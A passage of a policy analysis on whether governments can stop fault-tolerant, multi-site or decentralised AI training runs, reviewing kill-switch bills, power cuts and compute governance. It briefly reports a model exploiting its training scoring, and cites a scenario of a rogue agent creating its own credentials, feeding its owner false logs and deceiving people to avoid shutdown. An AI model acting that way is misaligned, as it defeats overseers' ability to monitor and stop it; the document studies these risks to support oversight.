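These cases show that a developer can stop its own training and keep some runs on hold for weeks. They are good evidence about what happens when the operator obeys, but much weaker evidence about a partial order, because in each case the company itself chose what to stop and when to resume.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted voluntarily. When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's August post describes its own measures as decisions within one company, as distinct from an industry-wide slowdown, which would need coordination with governments and some means of verification. Such commitments can also change. Axios notes that in February Anthropic withdrew its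 promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Amodei now argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that the law should require them.

The companies also divided their work by type of risk rather than by location. OpenAI examined whether a workload could reach the internet or run untrusted code, and Anthropic examined individual RL environments. An order against one building would stop the replicas there regardless of their risk, and the riskiest part of the run might continue elsewhere.

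Anthropic postponed the start of its next pre-training run, so that run had no replicas that could have continued without the others. OpenAI's August post calls its largest RL run "planned", but its September post says the company "restarted" it, so it isn't clear how far that run had got. None of the companies' accounts describes the loss of a site during training or says whether the software could have continued with fewer machines.

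The objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that fault tolerance makes a run unstoppable, because a developer that intends to follow an order can do so. But the objection does not refute the narrower claim that a partial order, by itself, stops less of a fault-tolerant run than of a synchronous one.

A developer's ability to stop a run also depends on people reacting in time. In its August post, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fault-tolerant run needs a decision like this to stop completely, whereas a synchronous run that loses a machine stops by itself within about a minute.

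### Slowing a run without ending it

The same flexibility could be useful to a regulator. If an authority closed part of a synchronous run to slow it down, the whole run would stop, at least until the operator had rearranged the job. A run that can shrink loses only the capacity the authority withdraws, so its operator might be more willing to accept a temporary limit, for example while inspectors examined one site.

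There are small precedents for deliberately shrinking a run. During the Crusoe test, engineers found a bad machine and cut the run to 25 of its 30 servers until they had a replacement, then returned to full size without stopping training. ElasWave accepts a scheduler's instructions to change a job's size. It also sets its chips' clock speeds within power and temperature limits, so in principle it could adapt to a cap on electricity. The operator controls the settings in both systems, and an authority would need to check that the relaunch software had not restored the missing machines.

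A limit of this kind delays the model but has little effect on what it can do. ElasWave keeps the amount of data in each step the same, so a smaller run follows nearly the same training path more slowly. If the concern is the finished model, throttling only gives the authority more time to act.

A full stop need not destroy a run either, because the operator normally keeps checkpoints. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to exploit the scoring. It went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed the environments and resumed. An authority that wants to pause training for a few weeks can therefore order a full stop without making the developer lose the model. Throttling is more useful when the authority wants some training to continue, or when it has power over only some of the sites and the operator has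 agreed to limit the rest.

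## Which parts of a run an order or a power cut would reach

Whether an order ends a training run depends on whom it binds and what it requires them to stop. An order to a developer to stop training a model covers every replica, wherever its machines are. If an authority instead closes one building or cuts its electricity, replicas elsewhere may keep running. Most of the shutdown powers that US politicians proposed in 2026 deal with finished models, and none had become law by the end of November.

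### The AI Kill Switch Act

The proposal closest to a general off switch is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the system
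- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, or other action in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (its parameters) and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify users, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, the telemetry or an on-site inspection. A company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day. A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

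The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps when writing the detailed rules, such as throttling a system's "compute allocation", the computing capacity available to it. An official could in principle apply such a limit to training, and a fault-tolerant run would continue on fewer machines.

### Why a model in training probably falls outside the bill

The bill never uses the word "training." It covers a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers that system to others through an online service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

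Suppose a developer sells model A, which earned $1 billion last year, and is now training a successor, model B. The bill covers the developer because of model A. Nobody outside the company can use model B, and it has earned nothing, so on a plain reading the bill does not cover it. Even if the developer released B in March 2027, B's own sales could not meet the revenue test until January 2028.

The bill could also be read more broadly. It would require companies to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology", which it defines only by the $100 million computing test, with no condition about release. Since model A already makes the developer a covered company, model B might count as another of its covered technologies. An unfinished model might still not count, because the test refers to a system "developed" with that much computing. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run on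 98,304 GPUs would take three weeks to use $100 million of computing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) follows the narrower reading and describes covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties.

An order to stop inference of a released model might also halt further reinforcement learning on that model, because the model has to generate its own attempts at each task, which is a form of inference. That would depend on whether officials and courts read "inference" to include training. Pre-training involves no inference, because the model learns from existing data.

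The Secretary could extend the bill's reach through its definitions of covered companies and covered technology, which the Department would have to update within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Department would have to consider, among other factors, the need to include organisations whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. That could justify covering a large run before the model is released.

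An order also needs a trigger, which can be interference with an instruction to shut a system down, unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. The bill describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but does not define other structured testing, so it is unclear whether an incident inside an RL environment would count.

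As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a stronger position in the new Congress, because House Democrats won a large majority in the November elections and have elected him caucus chair. A new law would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and the signature of President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that kill switches could attract enough votes from both parties to override a veto.

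### The sponsors' case and the objections

The sponsors of a bill to require AI kill switches argue that the government has no proper power to stop a dangerous system. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent examples. The first is the Hugging Face break-in. In the second, it says, the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, adds that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems when something goes wrong. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, expects companies with reliable controls to release products faster and win more customers.

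The break-in is an awkward example for the sponsors because it began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so it might fail both the release test and the rule about structured testing. Broadband Breakfast lists this as an open question for the next Congress. The sponsors describe the bill as a response to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", which fits the narrower reading that would exclude the break-in.

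The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the kill-switch effort to science fiction, such as a scenario in which an AI locks its controllers out of their servers and then attacks the electricity grid. In such a case, an order to the company would achieve little because the staff could not carry it out. A shutdown mechanism also creates a risk, because an intruder who gained control of it could switch off a system that hospitals or utilities depend on. The bill addresses this only by directing the Secretary to consider possible harm to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

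A large AI system has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many machines. Developers are therefore building several layers of defence. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could in principle stop machines at several sites without waiting for staff at each one.

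### California's recommendations

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations for new state laws, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set minimum standards, and independent organisations would test models at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design more capable AI without human input.

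Training is therefore subject to testing, but it's less clear that the shutdown power extends to it, because the summary applies that power to "models". *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, gives more detail. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. An order would take effect at once, although a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passes.

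The last condition could lead to a partial shutdown, because an official who traces a problem to one data centre might decide that closing it is the least restrictive measure. That would stop a synchronous run, but to stop a fault-tolerant run the official would have to show that a wider order was necessary. The Kill Switch Act's requirement that orders be proportionate to the incident could have the same effect.

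CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as a fallback if a company refuses to act. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down. For a fault-tolerant run, a useful demonstration would include stopping every replica and checking some minutes later that none had restarted.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. The main current state law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't give the state power to stop a model.

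California came close to a broader law in 2024, when the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch, but Newsom vetoed it, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts. The bill's definition of a "full shutdown" explicitly included the training of a covered model. Companies operating computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. An authority could therefore have turned to both the developer and the cluster operator.

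### Other federal bills and the EU

The clearest federal proposal on training is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its emergency section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, according to the *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Development" would normally include training, and "internal use" covers a model that the company has not yet released.

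*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster the size of Meta's would need about a month to do that many if each GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the limit on orders under this bill at about 45 days for a provisional order and generally 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew. An operator with a complete checkpoint could resume the run when the order expired. Civil penalties for violating an emergency order could reach $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

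Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and leave stricter state laws in place.

Several other proposals are less complete, including a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September, which would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block releases would not stop a training run in progress, but it would reduce the reward for finishing one.

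On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of a separate SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, describes the Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". It argues that this phrase, like California's "emergency", sets no measurable standard, so officials would have to interpret it under pressure.

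A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would make companies developing advanced AI suspend that work, including training, until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most mental tasks. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will bring the bill back in January.

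Anthropic's Dario Amodei made proposals on 30 November that included mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, and independent testing backed by a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A check before training avoids the problem of partial shutdowns because no replicas are running yet.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and already in force, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Act's definition of such models excludes those that companies are still using only for research, development or prototyping. However, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn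 this before training ends. The Commission may therefore know about a large run in progress, but Article 93 does not let it switch off the machines doing the training.

| Law or proposal | Status at the end of November 2026 | Does it reach training? | Whom or what it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Probably not, unless the Secretary widens the definitions | A company, for one AI system |
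| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Yes, through "development" | A developer, for one model |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Probably not | Models |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Unclear | Developers and dangerous models |
| Sanders–Casar bill | To return in January | Yes | Companies developing advanced AI |
| California's recommendations | Not binding | Testing yes, shutdown unclear | Developers and their models |
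| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Developers and operators of computing clusters |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | No | The provider of a model on the EU market |

### Cutting the power

All these measures depend on a company to carry out the order. Cutting the electricity could work without the company's cooperation, but a utility supplies buildings and does not know which jobs run inside them. A power cut therefore always stops everything at a site, including other customers' work.

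In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Brown University Climate Solutions Lab, 28 October 2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examined whether US officials could cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They found that if the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts, with grid disconnection as "at best a weak backstop".

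The paper ranks six possible responses from the most precise to the most disruptive. It covers models in use, so the last column of the table applies each response to a training run spread over several sites.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail against a rogue system | Effect on a multi-site training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | None until someone acts |
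| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials nobody knows about | Isolates a site, where a decoupled learner could keep training alone |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | Ends the run if it includes the relaunch software |
| 4. Shutdown of a facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Removes the replicas in that building |
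| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, colocation operators | Officials miss a network path or lack suitable legal powers | Same as rung 2 |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses machines abroad | Same as rung 4, once backup power ends |

Officials would want the sixth rung only after the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer might refuse to act, the developer might be unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or the people in charge might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable system could try to cause all four at once by deceiving or pressuring the people involved.

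The paper's example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials for itself and feeds its owner false logs. The original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. In a large pre-training run, by contrast, the developer normally controls the software at every site and can use the third rung.

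Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail today, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Some of these apply to training more than others.

The machines used for training should be easier to find than those running a rogue system. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. A building with thousands of GPUs draws a lot of electricity, and its utility knows where it is. Officials would still need the developer's records to learn which of these buildings were working on the same run.

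Many data centres have batteries that take over as soon as the grid supply fails, and generators that then run for as long as the operator has fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If that happened at a training site, the GPUs would keep sending heartbeats and the training software would not detect a failure.

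Some training sites have less backup power. Microsoft said that its Atlanta site, which it has linked to Wisconsin, has no on-site generators or battery systems for the GPUs because the grid supply is dependable. A grid cut would stop those GPUs almost at once. Operators can accept that risk more easily for training than for a service that customers use all day, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint. The paper's finding about backup power may therefore apply less to new training sites than to ordinary data centres.

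The legal difficulty would probably remain, because the same utilities, regulators and courts would be involved, but delay would often matter less. If a court took five days to approve an order against a pre-training run with 60 days left, the run would complete about a twelfth of its remaining work. Stopping RL training is more urgent when the model can use tools or reach the internet, as the OpenAI incidents showed, because the model could do harm before the order arrived.

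Even a lawful and immediate power cut to one building would stop only the part of the run in that building. If officials disconnected one of the four buildings in a run like Meta's, the other three would lose contact with its replicas and continue without them. To end the run this way, officials would have to cut power to every building at about the same time and keep it off. Even then, the operator could resume from a checkpoint stored elsewhere.

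### What a whole-run stop has to specify

To stop an entire fault-tolerant run, an order has to deal with each feature that lets the run survive a breakdown. Suppose an authority can legally stop a run with 12 replicas in four buildings, one of them owned by a cloud company.

The order should name the job rather than a building or a set of machines. The most stable description is the training of a particular model, together with any later job that starts from its checkpoints. A job number would not be enough, because a scheduler may assign a new one at each relaunch. A list of servers would also go out of date. At Meta's recorded failure rate, a run on 12,500 servers replaces about 29 a day, or about 7% of them in a month.

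The order must cover every participating site and host. The developer can tell its own staff to stop all 12 replicas, but the cloud company controls the power, the hardware and perhaps the scheduler in the fourth building. A separate instruction to that company lets the authority act if the developer doesn't respond. The order must also list sites that could join later. In Google's test with learners that came and went, a list made while only four were running would have missed the other 12.

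An order to stop a run has to cover the training processes as well as the service that coordinates them, because stopping the coordinator alone would not end every run. A torchft run can resume once its lighthouse restarts, and decoupled learners would probably keep training without their synchronizer.

An order should also cover spare machines, because they can join a run automatically. A torchft spare with a current copy of the model could continue the run by itself if the run's minimum were one replica. The operator can give the spares other work once it has removed them from the job.

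The operator should disable automatic restart before stopping the replicas, or software like the script in the Crusoe test would relaunch them. It should also remove the run's waiting jobs from the scheduler's queue. It can then stop the replicas and spares, and finally the coordinator.

An order also needs to specify what the operator may keep and when training may resume. The Kill Switch Act would protect a model's weights and telemetry, but a training run needs a complete checkpoint to continue exactly where it stopped. If the authority wants only a pause, it can let the operator save a checkpoint before stopping and name the sites that may store it. The order should also state who can approve a restart, because otherwise the run might restart when power returns or the order expires.

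Finally, the authority needs confirmation from each site. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to confirm that it had carried out an order, and officials would then verify this. That is a good basis, but for a run in four buildings, one statement from the developer is weaker evidence than a report from every host. The coordinator's records cannot replace those reports, because they look the same whether a site has stopped or only lost its network connection, and a decoupled learner at a disconnected site might still be training.

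Each host can check directly that the run's processes have ended, that the GPUs are idle or doing other work, and that no relaunch is waiting in the queue. It should check again a few minutes later, in case a replica has restarted.

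## Whether spreading a run over many sites weakens a government's power to stop it

An authority can order every site to stop only if it can find out where the sites are. When a single developer launches the run, the company's records show where they are. Some groups now train models on machines that outside participants connect over the internet, and the sites in those runs can change every hour.

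People often use "distributed training" and "decentralised training" interchangeably, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose separate meanings in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run over several distant pools of computing. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the machines and no central body coordinates them.

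### One developer with several large sites

Developers distribute training mainly because of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts is easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run on a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It forecasts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread runs this way. Kryś and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google have already used several data centres each for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, at distances the companies have not published.

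The developer still controls every site of such a run, and a dozen sites sharing 10 gigawatts would draw more than 800 megawatts each. An authority could easily find the sites and their owner.

### Runs that outsiders can join

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers on different continents, each with eight H100 GPUs. The company chose who could take part. The servers used DiLoCo, so each trained alone for about 38 minutes before they spent several minutes combining their results.

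Later runs did not limit participation to an approved list. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could help train. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but each round used no more than 20, and 16.9 on average. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes through cloud storage. A program called the validator tested whether each submission reduced the model's error, then chose which ones to include. Payments through a blockchain rewarded useful work. The organisers kept slightly more participants active than they needed, 24.4 on average, so that someone could quickly replace a participant who left.

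The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%.

Training an 8.6-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 terabytes of memory, far more than a consumer graphics card has, so Pluralis Research split its model into seven stages of consecutive layers and gave each contributor one stage. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained the model over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, or about 32 changes a day. A new machine started from an old checkpoint, received updates for 400 steps, and then spent 100 steps rebuilding its optimizer state before its work counted. The run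 was 63% as efficient as a conventional one on H100s, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Arithmetic operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Chosen participants |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Chosen participants |
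| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone who passed automatic checks |

The operation counts assume the usual six operations per parameter per token. The largest of these runs used about 0.5% of the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply.

### The control points that remain

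Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can depend on a centre. The machines may combine their results through a single server, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor them. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. New machines could join without approval, other participants would check their work with cryptographic proofs, and a replacement for a failed machine would get its instructions and data from its peers. Kryś and colleagues conclude that such a run might have no obvious point at which a government could intervene, and nobody obviously accountable for it. They wrote in July 2025 that no training protocol had got that far, although some developers were aiming to.

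The two open runs of 2026 had not reached that point either. Avraham and colleagues write that theirs "was not decentralized" because it needed machines belonging to Pluralis. A single service, the Authorizer, admitted each newcomer and issued a credential that expired unless the service renewed it. Only Pluralis machines averaged the copies of each stage, because a contributor that vanished halfway through would have spoiled the result. If Pluralis had switched off its machines, the averaging would have failed. The software shuts down any worker that misses two of its last three averaging rounds, so the contributors' machines would probably have stopped soon afterwards.

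Participants in the Covenant run relied on the validator to tell them which changes to apply, and exchanged those changes through one company's cloud storage. An order to the organisers could therefore have ended either run, but it could not have recalled what they had already released, which in Covenant's case included mid-training checkpoints.

### The distance to the frontier

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B finished later but falls within the range Epoch AI gave for internet runs. The biggest active network Epoch AI found could do 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, about a 300th of a frontier data centre's capacity.

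The networks are growing quickly, however. Epoch AI puts the growth of their largest runs at 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the networks would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that they can, because somebody has to contribute the chips. It looked at two precedents for the possible size of a network:

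- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days a network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the frontier models of around 2023.
- The machines that run Bitcoin represent about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of roughly one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

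These suggest room to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and Epoch AI expects no decentralised run to reach the frontier this decade.

That forecast compares the networks with a frontier that keeps advancing, but a government may care more about whether they can train a model above some fixed level of danger. At 20-fold annual growth, they would match the computing of the largest runs of 2025 in about 2.3 years, although the frontier would by then have advanced by a factor of about 40. Better training methods shorten the wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a network with a thousandth of the computing of the largest 2025 runs would match their ability in a little over six years, even if it never grew.

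### Rahman's estimate

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks what a determined and well-funded developer could do with many small sites under a proposed treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman assumes that every site stays at or below that threshold, that ordinary internet connections link the sites, and that the developer is willing to train for up to two years.

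His simulator starts from the total number of operations the chips perform and reduces it by several efficiency factors:

useful computing = total operations × η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The factor η_H covers the loss from synchronizing rarely, usually 2% to 10%. Compressing the exchanged data causes a loss of about 1% (η_comp). The largest penalty comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart, and its factor, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last factor, η_act, applies only if several sites share one copy of the model.

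A small site has only enough memory for a small model, and beyond a certain point, extra training improves a small model much less than it would a larger one. To correct for this, Rahman also estimates how much computing a well-designed central run would need to produce a model of the same quality.

| Useful computing (operations) | Comparison | Sites | Share of computing left after efficiency losses | Central run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
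|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in the proposed treaty | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU AI Act | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model of 2024 | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The run in the last row loses less to inefficiency than the one above it because the simulator lets pairs of sites share a model. At 10²⁵ operations, the distributed run costs about three times as much as a central one.

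Rahman concludes that small sites could exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as current frontier models. His numbers support the claim about thresholds better than the claim about capability. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model equal to one from a central run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, and is about a third of its estimate for GPT-5. Training methods have improved since GPT-4, so the model would be better than GPT-4 was, but it would still be well behind the leading models. Rahman considers his quality correction too harsh when a model has received only moderately more training than is ideal, but in the last row the excess is 51-fold.

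The two-year limit also depends on regulation under the treaty having slowed progress in chips, software and spending. At present rates of progress, the same reasoning gives a limit of about four and a half months, because a run started later on newer hardware would overtake a longer one. Doing the same work in that time would take more than five times as many chips, before counting the extra losses from having more sites. Rahman replies that six-month runs would still pass the relevant thresholds by a wide margin.

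### Broader doubts about controlling computing

Most proposals to regulate AI through computing assume that frontier training takes place in large, identifiable data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, calls this assumption increasingly fragile. Ansari writes that if distributed methods keep improving, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. Cloud companies can recognise training jobs with about 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but accuracy falls when a run uses several providers, because none of them sees the whole job.

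Ansari also reports a more radical objection by Mueller, who sees nothing in AI computing that sets it apart from other distributed computing. On this view, a government could regulate AI in general only by controlling all computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The objection is most convincing against attempts to control all computing. A rule about the largest concentrations of specialised chips would require much less control, as long as a dangerous model still requires such concentrations.

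Barnett doubts that this will remain true for long. He and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and start from the same proposed treaty, so their papers are not independent assessments. Barnett asks which developments could deprive governments of the option to restrain AI later. He lists four that would weaken limits on computing: distributed training, more efficient algorithms, new methods that get more ability out of a finished model, and a failure to restrict research that undermines the limits.

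He rates the spread of distributed training as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The two reinforce each other, because each gain in efficiency lets fewer unmonitored sites train the same model. Barnett wants governments to act at the training stage, since a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

### Why the worry may be overstated

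Current frontier runs remain easy to find. Rahman himself writes that developers cannot hide frontier data centres, because their power use and size show up in grid data and satellite images. Few companies can afford such sites, and those that can have little reason to spread their chips over many sites if a single cluster is cheaper and faster. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique that works for a volunteer network.

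Participants also need good hardware. Covenant required eight B200s to join, which excluded nearly everyone outside the industry, and Pluralis could admit consumer GPUs only by training a much smaller model. Kryś and colleagues therefore think that export controls on chips will remain useful. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could spread control over AI more widely and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They add that governments may not need to intervene if such networks stay far behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

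The disagreement comes down to three quantities that nobody has measured at the relevant scale.

The efficiency lost by training across many sites is uncertain. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing of a central run. Rahman estimates that efficiency falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 6.5 in his larger scenarios. The similarity of these estimates is only limited evidence that they are right, because both rely heavily on the same Google experiments. Rahman fitted his main factors to models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B provides a check at a larger model size, but it never combined more than 20 contributions at once.

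The minimum useful size of a site is also uncertain, because it depends on how well developers can split a large model between sites. Pluralis has split a model across weak machines, but only at 8.6 billion parameters. Rahman warns that his estimates for split models are especially sensitive to assumptions, and that cautious ones would cut the quality-adjusted result at 2,000 sites by about half.

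The third quantity is the share of the sites that one government can reach. According to Barnett, most AI chips are in US data centres, but the number elsewhere is growing rapidly. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that is 157,000, more than the 98,000 GPUs in Meta's full-scale test, so a small untracked share could still be a large number of chips.

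### Proposed responses

Rahman recommends limiting the total memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. A memory limit would force a developer to train a smaller model or divide it between sites, either of which wastes computing. He proposes a limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s, which ordinary research workstations and single servers would not reach. In his model, this raises the cost of an unregistered run of 10²⁵ operations by about 50% and requires about five times as many sites for the same quality. Barnett supports the memory limit and suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if the limit proves insufficient, although inspectors would then have to watch many more owners.

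More sites also mean more purchases and more staff who could report the run. Rahman therefore favours rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. He rates the main options as follows:

| Measure | Effect against companies and private groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
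| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
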